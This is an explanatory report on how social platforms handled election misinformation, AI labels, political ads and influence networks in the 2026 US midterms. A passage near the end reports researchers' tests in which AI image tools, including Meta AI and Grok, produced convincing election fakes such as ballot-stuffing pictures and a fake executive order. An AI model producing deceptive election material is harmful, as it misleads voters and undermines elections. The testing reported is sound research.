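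Twitter applied the policy again for the 2022 midterms. Its August 2022 rules covered "misleading claims" about election outcomes and called for labeling offending posts and not recommending them, according to The Washington Times (2022). Twitter could therefore act that autumn on a false claim about the midterm results but not on the same claim about 2020. X's current rule does not ban false claims about who won. It covers misleading claims about the actions of election officials, so X could apply it to some accusations of fraud during a count if it judged them serious enough.

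Meta's change concerned ads. In 2020, Facebook handled disputes over the result in ordinary posts mainly through labels, such as one adding the declared winner's name to presidential candidates' posts. It had a ban for ads, which in August 2022 covered those "calling into question the legitimacy of the midterm elections". Pitt Cyber lists a November 2022 change to the ad policy that allowed sponsors to claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Under those terms, sponsors could run ads casting doubt on the last presidential election but not on the vote then under way. Meta's February 2026 statement on the midterms did not repeat the ban, but the statement was a summary, so the omission does not prove that the company repealed it.

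YouTube had the strictest rule because it removed videos instead of labelling them. From December 2020, it removed new videos claiming that widespread fraud had changed the presidential result. It stopped doing so for past American presidential elections on June 2, 2023 (YouTube, *Elections misinformation policies*, 2023). Its current rules do not cover past results.

In September 2025 YouTube announced that creators it had banned for repeatedly breaking election or COVID-19 rules it had since dropped could return. This went further than dropping the rules because it reopened the platform to the people who had broken them most persistently. Musk had offered a similar "general amnesty" to suspended Twitter accounts in November 2022.

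TikTok is an exception. An older version of its *Integrity and Authenticity* guidelines banned misinformation about the final outcome of an election, and its 2025 list of banned claims still covered election results. As written, that rule applies to false claims about the 2020 results as well as the 2026 results.

Issue One, an American political reform group, describes Musk's purchase of Twitter in late October 2022 as the turning point in the industry's retreat. Twitter had stopped acting on claims about the 2020 election nine months earlier, and Meta had also begun its retreat before the purchase. WHYY's *Meta mum on election misinformation efforts as midterms loom* reported ahead of the 2022 vote that Meta was "quietly curtailing" some safeguards. A critic who compares 2026 with 2020 can count all three changes to stolen-election rules as losses, but only YouTube's offer to banned creators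 is new since 2024.

### How software decides which posts to remove

Platforms carry too many posts for people to read them all, so a program called a classifier sorts them first. It is trained on posts that human reviewers have marked as breaking or obeying a rule, and it gives each new post a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the post more closely resembles the violations in the training set. The platform sets two thresholds. Software removes posts above the upper one, reviewers look at posts between the two, and posts below the lower one stay up unless a user reports them.

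Suppose users publish a million posts about voting in one day, and 1,000 of those posts break the voter-interference rule. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Classifier's score (invented) | Posts that break the rule | Posts that obey the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 500 | 100 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Below 0.80 | 200 | 996,200 |

If the software removes every post that scores at least 0.80, it takes down 800 of the 1,000 violations and 2,800 innocent posts. Those 2,800 are fewer than three in every thousand innocent posts, but wrongful removals still outnumber correct ones by more than three to one because innocent posts are so much more common. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces wrongful removals to 100 but leaves 500 violations online.

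Human reviewers can improve this result. Suppose the software removes the posts above 0.95 and sends the 3,000 in the middle band to reviewers who judge nine out of ten correctly. The reviewers remove 270 of the 300 violations in that band and wrongly remove 270 of the 2,700 innocent posts. Together, the software and reviewers remove 770 violations and 370 innocent posts. That is almost as many violations as the software caught alone at the lower threshold, with about an eighth of the wrongful removals.

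The improvement depends on having enough reviewers. If each person checks 200 posts a day, the middle band needs 15 people. With five, 2,000 posts a day go unread, and the platform must either leave them all up or let the software decide. Staff cuts can therefore increase both missed violations and wrongful removals. McSherry (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts in *Social Media When Elections Are Close* that perfect moderation at scale is impossible. She argues that powerful platforms must still try to get reasonably close, especially when political participation is at stake.

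### Meta's narrower scanning and its return to recommending politics

When Meta announced the end of American fact-checking in January 2025, it also cut back its scanning for violations. It would still scan for illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but would wait for someone to report a post before acting on less serious ones. It also said that its systems would need greater confidence before removing anything, which amounts to raising the upper threshold in the example. Meta argued that the old system made too many mistakes, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been wrong.

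Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that the company would catch "less bad stuff". Nineteen House Democrats quoted that remark to him in an August 2026 letter, which Kevin Mullin's office (2026) published. In the invented example, if users reported only 300 of the 1,000 violations and Meta did no scanning of its own, the other 700 would stay up however good its reviewers were.

Relying on user reports is especially risky for false voting instructions, because people who believe a wrong voting date have no reason to report it. Meta did not mention voter interference in its list of serious violations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company still scans for it. Meta said in its 2026 election statement that it removes violating content "when we become aware of it", which would be true with or without scanning.

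Meta also reversed its policy on political recommendations in January 2025. Facebook began testing a reduction in political content in February 2021, and in February 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending it from accounts that a user did not follow. Meta now selects political posts based on each user's predicted interest, as it did before the limits. As a result, candidates and news outlets can reach more strangers, but so can people who post false claims. The old limits offered some protection against false claims but also held back accurate political posts. They did not exist during the 2020 campaign, so removing them reduces protection only in comparison with later elections.

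Under the two decisions, Meta looks for fewer violations and shows political posts to more people who did not ask for them. Its enforcement reports provide only limited evidence of the effect. Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 as in the previous quarter. A higher threshold should reduce mistakes, but the drop does not show how many violations the company missed.

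Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cover the second half of 2025. Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of posts made on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, which is fewer than 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. The percentage looks small because Meta divides by all posts, not just those it removed. In the invented example with human reviewers, wrongful removals were less than 0.04 per cent of all posts but almost a third of removals. Meta added that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a brief period late in the year.

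Meta's published measure of missed violations is prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Meta said prevalence had stayed consistent in most problem areas. On Facebook, the figure for violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20 per cent to 0.15–0.16 per cent. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers. Prevalence can therefore change even when what people post does not, and it can stay flat if a company narrows its rules so that fewer posts count as violations.

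None of the report's main findings concerned false election claims. The Oversight Board (2026) complained in October that Meta often cites figures for activity, such as the number of ads stored or accounts removed. The company still had no public measure of how well its election work succeeds or where it fails, although the Board had asked for one after Brazil's 2022 election. Meta has also moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports, so its figures for the midterm campaign should appear in 2027. By then it will use AI to help estimate prevalence, which may make those figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

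### Language models in place of reviewers

In 2026, Meta began replacing many of its reviewers with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For years it had used simpler AI to detect spam and abuse, and paid people at companies such as Accenture to check posts by hand. In March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the plan to cut back on those contractors. According to Social Media Today, Meta said it would introduce the new systems over several years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods.

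By June the models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta aimed to automate at least 90 per cent of reviews in some categories of violation by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, overstates this goal, which applied to reviews in those categories and not to the whole workforce.

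Meta says that in its own tests the models made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. If that holds for election posts, the change could strengthen enforcement, including on election night, when human reviewers can tire or run out of time. But the figures are averages, and Meta has not given separate results for election claims. The models could do better than people on nudity, which accounts for many reviews, but worse on sarcastic posts about ballots.

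Meta employees told The Guardian in November, soon after the vote, that the company's new moderation systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Meta replied that the new systems were faster and more accurate than people and that users could appeal.

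The best-known mistake of the campaign came on October 17, when Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a national protest coalition, during a day of action to encourage early voting. The account disappeared for about 90 minutes at the height of the day's events, and its administrators could not get back in for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. A language model's misreading of a post was probably not the cause.

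On that account, the failure came from software that looks for suspicious behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how well language models judge what a post means. It does show that an automatic decision can silence a political group on a day when timing matters. The Oversight Board asked why No Kings was not in Meta's cross-check programme, in which a person reviews cases involving certain accounts before the company acts. During Brazil's presidential election that month, Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the two campaigns' ad accounts within two hours, according to Wallace. The company can evidently provide quick human review for a few accounts.

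### How many people do the work

Most public staffing figures date from 2022 and 2023 and measure different things. Pitt Cyber's tracker records most of the cuts. The two Meta figures for August 2022 come from Meta and from a blog post by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, which The Washington Times (2022) reported.

| Company | Date | Reported figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
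| Meta | August 2022 | More than 40,000 people working on safety and security | Meta |
| Meta | August 2022 | Hundreds of people across 40 teams focused on the midterms | Nick Clegg |
| Twitter | November 2022 | 15 per cent of trust and safety staff cut, days before the midterms | Pitt Cyber |
| Meta | January 2023 | Contracts ended for 200 moderators; more than 100 trust and safety staff laid off | Pitt Cyber |
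| Twitter | April 2023 | 80 per cent of all staff dismissed | Business Insider, via Pitt Cyber |
| Meta | June 2023 | 80 per cent of staff working on election issues laid off | Senate committee, via Pitt Cyber |
| YouTube | June 2023 | One global misinformation policy lead remaining | Senate committee letter, via Pitt Cyber |
| X | September 2023 | Half of the election integrity team cut, including its leaders | Pitt Cyber |

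The Senate committee's figure for Meta matches a June 2022 New York Times report that the company's core election team had shrunk from about 300 people to about 60, also a fall of 80 per cent. Both figures may be based on the same information, so one should not count as independent confirmation of the other. They are also hard to reconcile with Clegg's "hundreds of people" in 2022, unless Meta counted employees in other departments who spent part of their time on the election.

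The YouTube figure counts only policy leads, who help write the rules that reviewers and software apply. Having only one person in that post could slow YouTube's response to a new kind of false claim, but it does not mean that only one employee dealt with misinformation. In 2026 YouTube described an "Intelligence Desk" that watches for new trends in harmful content, but did not say how many people work there.

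According to Pitt Cyber, The New York Times found that Meta had also given up its war room by September 2024, ahead of that year's election. Yet in 2026 Meta said that it still ran an Election Operations Center, where investigators, engineers, data scientists and lawyers monitor problems in real time. Wallace treats the center as a new name for the war room that Facebook opened in 2018 with more than two dozen experts. Meta may have closed the dedicated room and kept a looser arrangement between departments. The company has not disclosed the center's size, which would help show how much it has cut.

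No platform appears to have published a count of its American election staff for 2025 or 2026. Meta instead reports spending more than $30 billion on safety and security over the last decade. That total doesn't show whether annual spending has fallen since 2021, when Meta reported roughly $5 billion, because it includes earlier years when the company spent less. In August 2026, the House Democrats asked Meta to provide its election headcount and budget for 2020, 2024 and 2026 by September 18.

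The recent evidence about Meta's staff comes mainly from insiders. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes The Guardian's account of moderation by "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Such cuts are serious if typical, but the description came from one employee and did not single out election work. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, relays a Reuters report that Meta's leaders had decided to shrink teams by 60 per cent because of AI before Zuckerberg changed his mind. The 60 per cent should not be counted as a cut to election staff, because the plan covered the whole company and Meta dropped it.

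Other companies have disclosed even less. X gave trust and safety staffing numbers to the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2024 but has published no election figure since. Google said before the midterms that its trust and safety staff and threat investigators worked around the clock, but gave no number. TikTok signed a deal in January 2026 that put its American business under a new joint venture. The venture is responsible for moderating content in the United States, but its owners have not disclosed how many people do that work. TikTok's last broad indication came in 2025, when it said automation identified and took down over 85 per cent of the content it removed, according to Briefly's *TikTok Updates Community Guidelines to Address AI Misinformation*.

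The figures for 2022 and 2023 support ISD's finding of smaller trust and safety teams at Meta and X, and the insiders' reports suggest that Meta has continued to cut its teams. This evidence does not allow a precise estimate of how many fewer people protected the 2026 election than the 2024 one.

### Automated review of Meta's own product changes

Besides moderating posts after people write them, a company can prevent harm by reviewing new features and ranking changes before they reach users. At Meta, teams of specialists carried out these risk reviews. An engineer who wanted to change how Facebook recommended posts had to describe the plan to reviewers, who could ask for safeguards or delay the launch.

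Suppose a team wants to give predicted replies more weight in ranking the feed. Tests show that people spend longer on the app with this change, so the team wants to launch it before November. A reviewer who has worked on elections might point out that false claims about ballots attract many angry replies and would rise in the feed after the change. The team could then exempt political posts or wait until after the vote. Either choice might keep millions of people from seeing the false claims, without a moderator having to remove anything.

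In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its privacy and integrity risk assessments. "Integrity" is Meta's term for work on problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Current and former employees told NPR that AI was poorly suited to such judgments. In the replies example, the election risk would come up only if the questionnaire covered it or the AI system flagged it.

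Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex problems. This is reasonable if Meta sorts the cases well, since many product changes are trivial and specialists have limited time. But a small adjustment to a ranking weight may look routine to the team proposing it and still change what millions of voters see. The 90 per cent figure was an upper limit in a plan. Meta has not disclosed what share of reviews it had automated by the midterms, or whether a person reviewed the changes it made to its feeds during the campaign.

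## Labels for AI-made content and rules for political ads

Platforms wrote most of their rules on AI-made content after the 2020 election. TikTok and Google began requiring disclosure in 2023, and Meta followed in January 2024. These rules added a protection, but platforms can label AI-made fakes only when they can identify them, and every method of identifying them has serious gaps.

### How a platform learns that AI made a file

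The simplest way to identify AI-made content is to ask the person who posts it. YouTube and TikTok require creators to declare realistic AI-made content when they upload it, and Meta and Google ask political advertisers to do the same. The platform then adds a label. Established campaigns have a reason to comply because they could lose their advertising accounts. But the makers of the Russia-linked fake video of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, which appeared on October 20, were unlikely to declare that it was AI-made.

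Provenance signals do not depend on the honesty of the person who posts. The program that makes an image records its origin, either in metadata attached to the file or in a watermark within the picture. The best-known metadata standard is Content Credentials, which lets people digitally sign images and videos so that others can see their history, as the University of Illinois News Bureau explained. It works in three steps:

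1. The program calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. It writes a statement such as "made with this AI tool", adds the hash, and signs both with a secret key.
3. A platform that receives the file recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If both are correct, the platform knows which tool made the image and that nobody has changed it since.

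Content Credentials are stored as metadata with the image, so they are easily lost. Many apps discard metadata when they compress a file, and taking a screenshot creates a new file without it. A missing record doesn't show whether an image is AI-made, because most genuine photographs have none either. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see this.

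A watermark can survive some of this handling because it is part of the picture. Suppose a generator picks 10,000 spots in an image and makes each one lighter or darker, following a secret pattern, by too little for a viewer to see. In an ordinary photograph, about 50 per cent of the spots would match the pattern by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If 53 per cent match, the result is six standard deviations above chance, which all but rules out coincidence. Compression spoils some of the spots but may leave enough matches to detect. Real systems, such as Google's SynthID, use neural networks to place and read a more complicated pattern.

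Detecting a watermark requires knowing its pattern, so a company can most easily recognise images from its own tools. PolitiFact (2026) found that Google's chatbot, Gemini, could identify one campaign image as made with Google's AI. That check would have found nothing if the image had come from a program that adds no watermark, including many that people can run on their own computers.

Detection software looks for traces that AI leaves by accident, such as unnatural textures or lip movements that don't match the sound. It works without the cooperation of whoever made the file or the AI tool. But compression blurs those traces, new generators leave different ones, and a real video with one altered sentence contains very few. As with the classifiers that enforce other rules, even a small error rate also means that many real photographs are labelled as fake.

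Meta had a related problem in 2024, when photographers complained that it had put the label "Made with AI" on real pictures that they had only retouched. The metadata was accurate, since their editing software had used AI, but the label was misleading. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. For content that people had only edited with AI, it moved the label into a menu in September, where fewer users would see it.

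### From removing deepfakes to labelling them

Meta's labels replaced a ban that covered fewer kinds of fakes. In January 2020 the company banned AI-made videos likely to convince viewers that someone had said something they hadn't. The ban did not cover fake audio, or videos that showed people doing things they hadn't done. The Oversight Board called the rule incoherent in February 2024. In July, Meta stopped removing videos under it and relied on its new labels for AI-made images, audio and video. Meta can use a more prominent label when a fake is especially likely to deceive the public on an important matter.

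Since Meta ended fact-checking in the US, it no longer demotes unpaid deepfakes on Facebook that break no other rule, though they can get an AI label or a community note. Its policies cover many more kinds of fakes than they did in 2020, but it does less about the worst ones.

The table lists the main rules for American users, several of which date from 2023 or 2024. In June 2026, the law firm Wiley's guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* noted that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had disclosure rules specifically for political ads.

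| Platform | Political ads | AI disclosure in those ads | Unpaid deepfakes | Pause around election day | Ad library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, after an identity check | Required for realistic AI-made or altered people and events | "AI info" label; removal only if the post breaks another rule | No new political ads in the final week in 2020, 2022 and 2024 | Yes |
| Google and YouTube | Yes, after an identity check | Required for realistic AI-made or altered people and events | Creators must declare them; YouTube adds a label | No election ads after polls closed in 2020 and 2024 | Yes |
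| X | Yes, since 2023 | No separate rule announced | Label or removal possible if a fake is likely to cause widespread confusion or harm | None announced | A downloadable list |
| TikTok | No, since 2019 | Not applicable | Creators must label them; ban on fakes that mislead about matters of public importance | Not applicable | None for American political ads |
| Snapchat | Yes, after human review | Reviewers check for deceptive use of AI | Ban on manipulated media meant to mislead | None announced | Yes |

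X has loosened its rules on political ads the most, by lifting Twitter's ban. Meta's and Google's pauses on political ads have been shorter since 2020. In its review of the 2024 campaign, PolitiFact listed Meta's disclosure rule and TikTok's automatic labels among the safeguards that experts thought had limited the harm from AI.

Meta's final-week block applies only to new ads, so a deepfake ad launched ten days before the vote can run until election day unless Meta takes it down for another reason.

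### Advertisers who ignored the rules

Meta has struggled to enforce its ad rules even against scammers. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025) identified 63 scam advertisers that had together run more than 150,000 political ads on Meta's platforms and spent $49 million. They used deepfakes of Elon Musk and politicians such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders to promote government benefits that did not exist, often to older people. Meta disabled some of the ads and accounts, but often only after the advertisers had spent large sums.

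An earlier ProPublica investigation found similar networks running ads with undisclosed deepfakes of national political figures, which Meta had banned. Some people who clicked on the ads unknowingly signed up for monthly credit card charges, and others lost their health insurance after an agent switched their plans.

These advertisers were trying to make money, not change votes, but they bought their ads through the same system as campaigns and under the same disclosure rule. If that system let through tens of millions of dollars' worth of deceptive ads, a disclosure box is unlikely to stop a political group that is willing to lie.

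### What an ad library shows, and the ads that expired in 2025

An ad library lets outsiders find ads that the platform's reviewers missed. Meta's library shows each political ad, the sponsor's name, and ranges for how much the sponsor spent and how many times the ad appeared on screen. People outside the target audience can therefore see what a campaign told other voters.

Syracuse University researchers used Meta's public ad data to study more than 2,200 groups that mentioned a presidential candidate in Facebook or Instagram ads between September 2023 and May 2024. According to ABC News' *Political ads on social media rife with misinformation and scams*, the groups spent nearly $19 million on ads that drew more than a billion views. The researchers found scams and misleading claims about elections among the ads. In 2026, PolitiFact used Meta's ad library to report that a later set of AI-made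 ads about Talarico had appeared about 1.4 million times on Facebook. Nobody outside Meta could produce a comparable figure for an unpaid post.

Pitt Cyber's list of cuts includes Meta's May 2025 decision to remove expired political ads from the library. Meta opened the library in May 2018 and promised to keep each political ad for seven years, so the oldest ads reached that limit in May 2025. Meta was probably applying its original limit rather than shortening it.

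If so, the removal had little effect on voters in 2026, because the library still held current ads and those from 2020, 2022 and 2024. But every ad from the 2018 midterms had passed the limit by the end of 2025, so researchers who had not saved copies could no longer compare the 2026 campaign with the first midterm in the archive. Ads from the 2020 presidential campaign will begin to disappear in 2027 unless Meta extends the limit.

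### The AI-made ads of the 2026 campaign

The best count of AI-made political ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track election advertising. Its staff looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports about AI-made ads, and watched for AI images in the ads they already tracked. They took spending estimates for each ad from AdImpact, an advertising research firm.

The Wesleyan Media Project published the first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the second in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) updated the figures to October 11.

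| Published | AI-made ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48 per cent | 70 per cent |
| September 4, 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31 per cent | 80 per cent |
| October 15, 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27 per cent | 81 per cent |

Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 campaign. After the vote, Deck (2026) cited a higher total from Poynter, $187 million, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, written for the journalism site Nieman Lab. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and groups affiliated with the Republicans ran 90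 per cent of the ads.

These totals cover the full cost of showing any ad that used AI, however little of it AI had made. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that some sponsors used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, while others used it to fake a candidate. Spending on deepfakes was therefore lower than the headline figure. The September total for AI-made ads was less than 3 per cent of the almost $3 billion that advertisers had already spent on political ads by August 9, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026).

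On the other hand, the project's staff are sure they missed some ads, because AI use can be impossible to see. They are also more likely to miss ads without a disclaimer, since they search partly by looking for disclaimers. So the true share of AI-made ads that disclosed AI use was probably below 27 per cent.

The share with disclaimers fell at each count. Of the 56 ads the project added between September and October, only about nine carried one. Sponsors may have become less willing to disclose AI use as it became common. The project's staff may also have got better at spotting ads without disclaimers, in which case sponsors' behaviour may have changed less than the share did.

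These figures don't measure how well platforms enforced their rules. The count combines online ads with those on broadcast television and streaming services, and federal law forbids broadcast stations to censor candidates' ads. On Facebook, an AI-made handshake may not need a disclosure. A sponsor can also comply by ticking Meta's box, which puts the disclosure beside the ad but adds no disclaimer to the video itself. Measuring compliance would require checking each realistic fake on Facebook and YouTube against the label the platform displayed with it.

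No federal rule requires a disclaimer when a political ad uses AI. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), two political scientists who help direct the Wesleyan project, blame the patchwork of state laws for the many ads without disclaimers. Greenwood counted 30 states that required some form of disclaimer. A few, including Colorado and Washington, also require a label in the file's metadata, according to the Wiley guide. A platform that discards metadata would remove that label too.

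In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republicans said AI-made ads were cheaper and easier to produce than traditional ones. By June, some campaigns were voluntarily disclosing their use of AI, but fictitious scenes of opponents had become common, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

### What the label on the Talarico video told viewers

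In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, released an AI-generated video in which Talarico appeared to read out his old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny capitals in the bottom right-hand corner, and The American Prospect (2026) warned that many voters might miss them and believe he had recorded the speech.

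The label was accurate, and because it was part of the picture, it stayed there when people downloaded the video and posted it elsewhere. A label that Facebook or YouTube adds stays on the original post and may not appear on a copy.

But the label did not identify which parts were fake. PolitiFact established that Talarico had written the posts and that only the clips of him reading them were fake. Viewers who missed the label could wrongly believe that he had recently repeated those words on camera, while those who noticed it could wrongly assume that the committee had invented the quotations. A more useful label would have read something like "Talarico wrote these posts, but AI made this video of him reading them."

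The same two words would have been equally accurate on an ad from his opponent, Ken Paxton. It showed an AI-made Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that Rogelberg describes as fabricated. Paxton's ad faked both the words and the performance, which is a much more serious deception than the committee's use of real words in a fake performance. A general AI label doesn't distinguish between the two.

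Labels also do a poor job of separating jokes from deception. The Texas Tribune (2026) found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label on a parody that few viewers would mistake for real footage, from a channel that turns public figures into children. Senator John Cornyn's AI-made video of a Republican rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" was more sophisticated and had no disclosure. Viewers who get used to labels on obvious jokes may assume that unlabeled videos are real.

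A 2025 study found that people struggle to identify deepfake videos and that such videos affect their opinions, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). Labels help viewers identify the videos but may not stop the videos from influencing them. Travis Ridout told Fortune that voters might absorb misinformation from an ad even when they recognised it as AI-made. He also worried that some would stop believing anything they saw.

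In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, which Greenwood reported, 95 per cent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to use AI to show an opponent saying something they had never said. A label does not meet that objection, because the ad still shows the fake. Javaid (2026) reported after the election, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that the ads had not swayed voters. Talarico's win is consistent with that but does not show how many votes he lost because of the fakes.

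### The Munich accord and its end date

Twenty companies signed the Munich accord in February 2024, and others joined later. The first signatories included Google, Meta, TikTok, Snap and X, so the accord covered the owners of all seven main platforms. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The aim was for companies whose tools can create fakes to work with the companies that distribute them.

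The accord covered convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively faked candidates or election officials, or that gave voters false information about how to vote. Besides public education, the companies promised to:

- develop provenance signals and tools for detecting fakes
- assess the risk that their AI models could produce deceptive election content
- try to detect such content on their platforms and respond to it appropriately
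- share what they learned with each other, and tell the public about their policies

The wording left each company a lot of freedom, because "appropriately" could mean removing a fake, labelling it, or deciding that it was satire. The accord set no deadlines, numerical targets or penalties for failure. It is unclear whether the accord would have covered the Republican committee's video, which quoted real posts and carried a label.

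The agreement's most important limit was that its promises, made for the "2024 Elections" named in its full title, expired at the end of that year. Companies could keep their own rules afterwards, as Meta did with its disclosure rule for ads, but they were no longer jointly committed to doing so. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, told The American Prospect in 2026 that platforms should renew their 2024 promises.

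Harper said in December 2025 that campaigns had avoided deepfakes in 2024 mainly because they expected voters to punish them, and that this fear was fading, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Harper added that the political incentives for technology companies to act were "not strong right now". The accord lapsed as campaigns were losing their main reason to avoid deepfakes.

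Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat running for re-election, still held the companies to the accord. On October 21 he told reporters that they had "hugely failed" to keep their promise to take down or clearly label AI-made election fakes, a charge he had also made in a letter to 25 companies, according to *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* (Belmore, 2026). The companies had made a weaker promise than Warner described, and it had already expired. The low share of AI-made ads with disclaimers supports his complaint about poor labelling, although many of the AI-made ads ran on television, which the accord did not cover.

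### Image tools owned by the platforms

Google, Meta and X provide both image generators and the platforms where people post the images, so they could refuse to make a fake or mark it before it reached anyone. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. Ahmed (2026), a member of the research team, describes the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

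In the text part of the study, all six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections, though they made some factual errors. But every tool the researchers tested produced convincing false images, such as a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a fake government memo about ineligible voters.

Two of the tools owned by platform companies had become more permissive by October:

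| Tool | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google | Put a visible watermark on its images in the spring but not in October |
| Meta AI | Meta | Refused in April to make an image of a fake executive order on mail voting; made it in October, with some garbled text |
| Grok | X | Did not decline requests for images based on familiar election conspiracy theories |

The finding on Grok comes from Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), which reported the same failure for Gemini and ChatGPT. The researchers also got a response from Grok stating that its list of disallowed activities did not include election disinformation. If that was accurate, X had no specific rule for the model to follow. But chatbots often describe their own rules incorrectly, so the response is weak evidence of X's policy.

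The evidence of a change at Meta also comes from a single image. The same request to the same model can fail one day and succeed on another, so the result does not prove that Meta relaxed its rules. The missing watermark on Gemini's images is a clearer loss for voters, because people can see a visible mark without special software and it remains in a screenshot. Google also puts invisible SynthID watermarks in its images, but these help only people who think to check for them.

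OpenAI's ChatGPT improved over the same period. In the earlier tests it sometimes responded to requests about election fraud with realistic fakes, but in October it consistently produced cartoons. OpenAI does not own any of the seven platforms, but this improvement suggests that Google, Meta and X could have tightened their tools before the vote.

Most of the chatbots also could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, sometimes including files they had made themselves, so Gemini's success with PolitiFact's image was not typical. The chatbots still failed when the researchers tested them again after California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. The law requires large AI companies to put provenance data in the images their tools make and to offer the public free detection tools. A separate California requirement that large platforms read provenance data and show it to users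 does not begin until January 2027.

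## How covert influence networks are found, and what was lost

Covert influence networks can operate without posting falsehoods or AI-made pictures, so fact-checks, bans on false claims and AI labels can all miss them. Platforms have relied on their own investigators and on tips from federal agencies and outside researchers to find these networks. Meta was still removing networks in 2026, but by then most of the federal offices that tracked foreign influence had closed or shrunk, and researchers had lost much of their access to the platforms' data.

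### From a lead to a removal

In August 2026, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* described a small Iranian network that targeted Americans. Its operators used 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts to pose as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians, hoping to collaborate with them. Some posts were anti-Republican, but many real Americans post similar content, so the posts alone would not have exposed the network. The operators also connected only through internet addresses in the United States and Canada.

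Investigators look for traces that link the accounts in a covert network. Platforms can see IP addresses, login patterns, devices and connections among accounts, but outsiders can see none of these (DiResta, 2026, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*). A single shared trait means little, but several together can be strong evidence that accounts are linked.

Suppose investigators know of one fake account on a platform with 10 million accounts. One account in 100 uses the same hosting company, one in 1,000 dates from the same week, and one in 500 regularly links to the same obscure website. If the traits were unrelated, the number of accounts with all three by chance would be:

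10,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000 × 500) = 0.2

Finding 30 such accounts would therefore suggest a common operator. These numbers are invented, and in practice the traits are often related. For example, volunteers in one campaign office may share an internet connection, join in the same week and post the same links. So investigators also need evidence of deception, such as an operator in Tehran claiming to be a student in Atlanta.

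Timing can also offer clues. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Meta found a Russian network whose operators had prepared Facebook Pages months in advance, using some to post genuine news. They renamed the Pages at the same time, just before starting their campaign. In another network, separate accounts posted identical messages within moments of each other, which suggested a script was running them.

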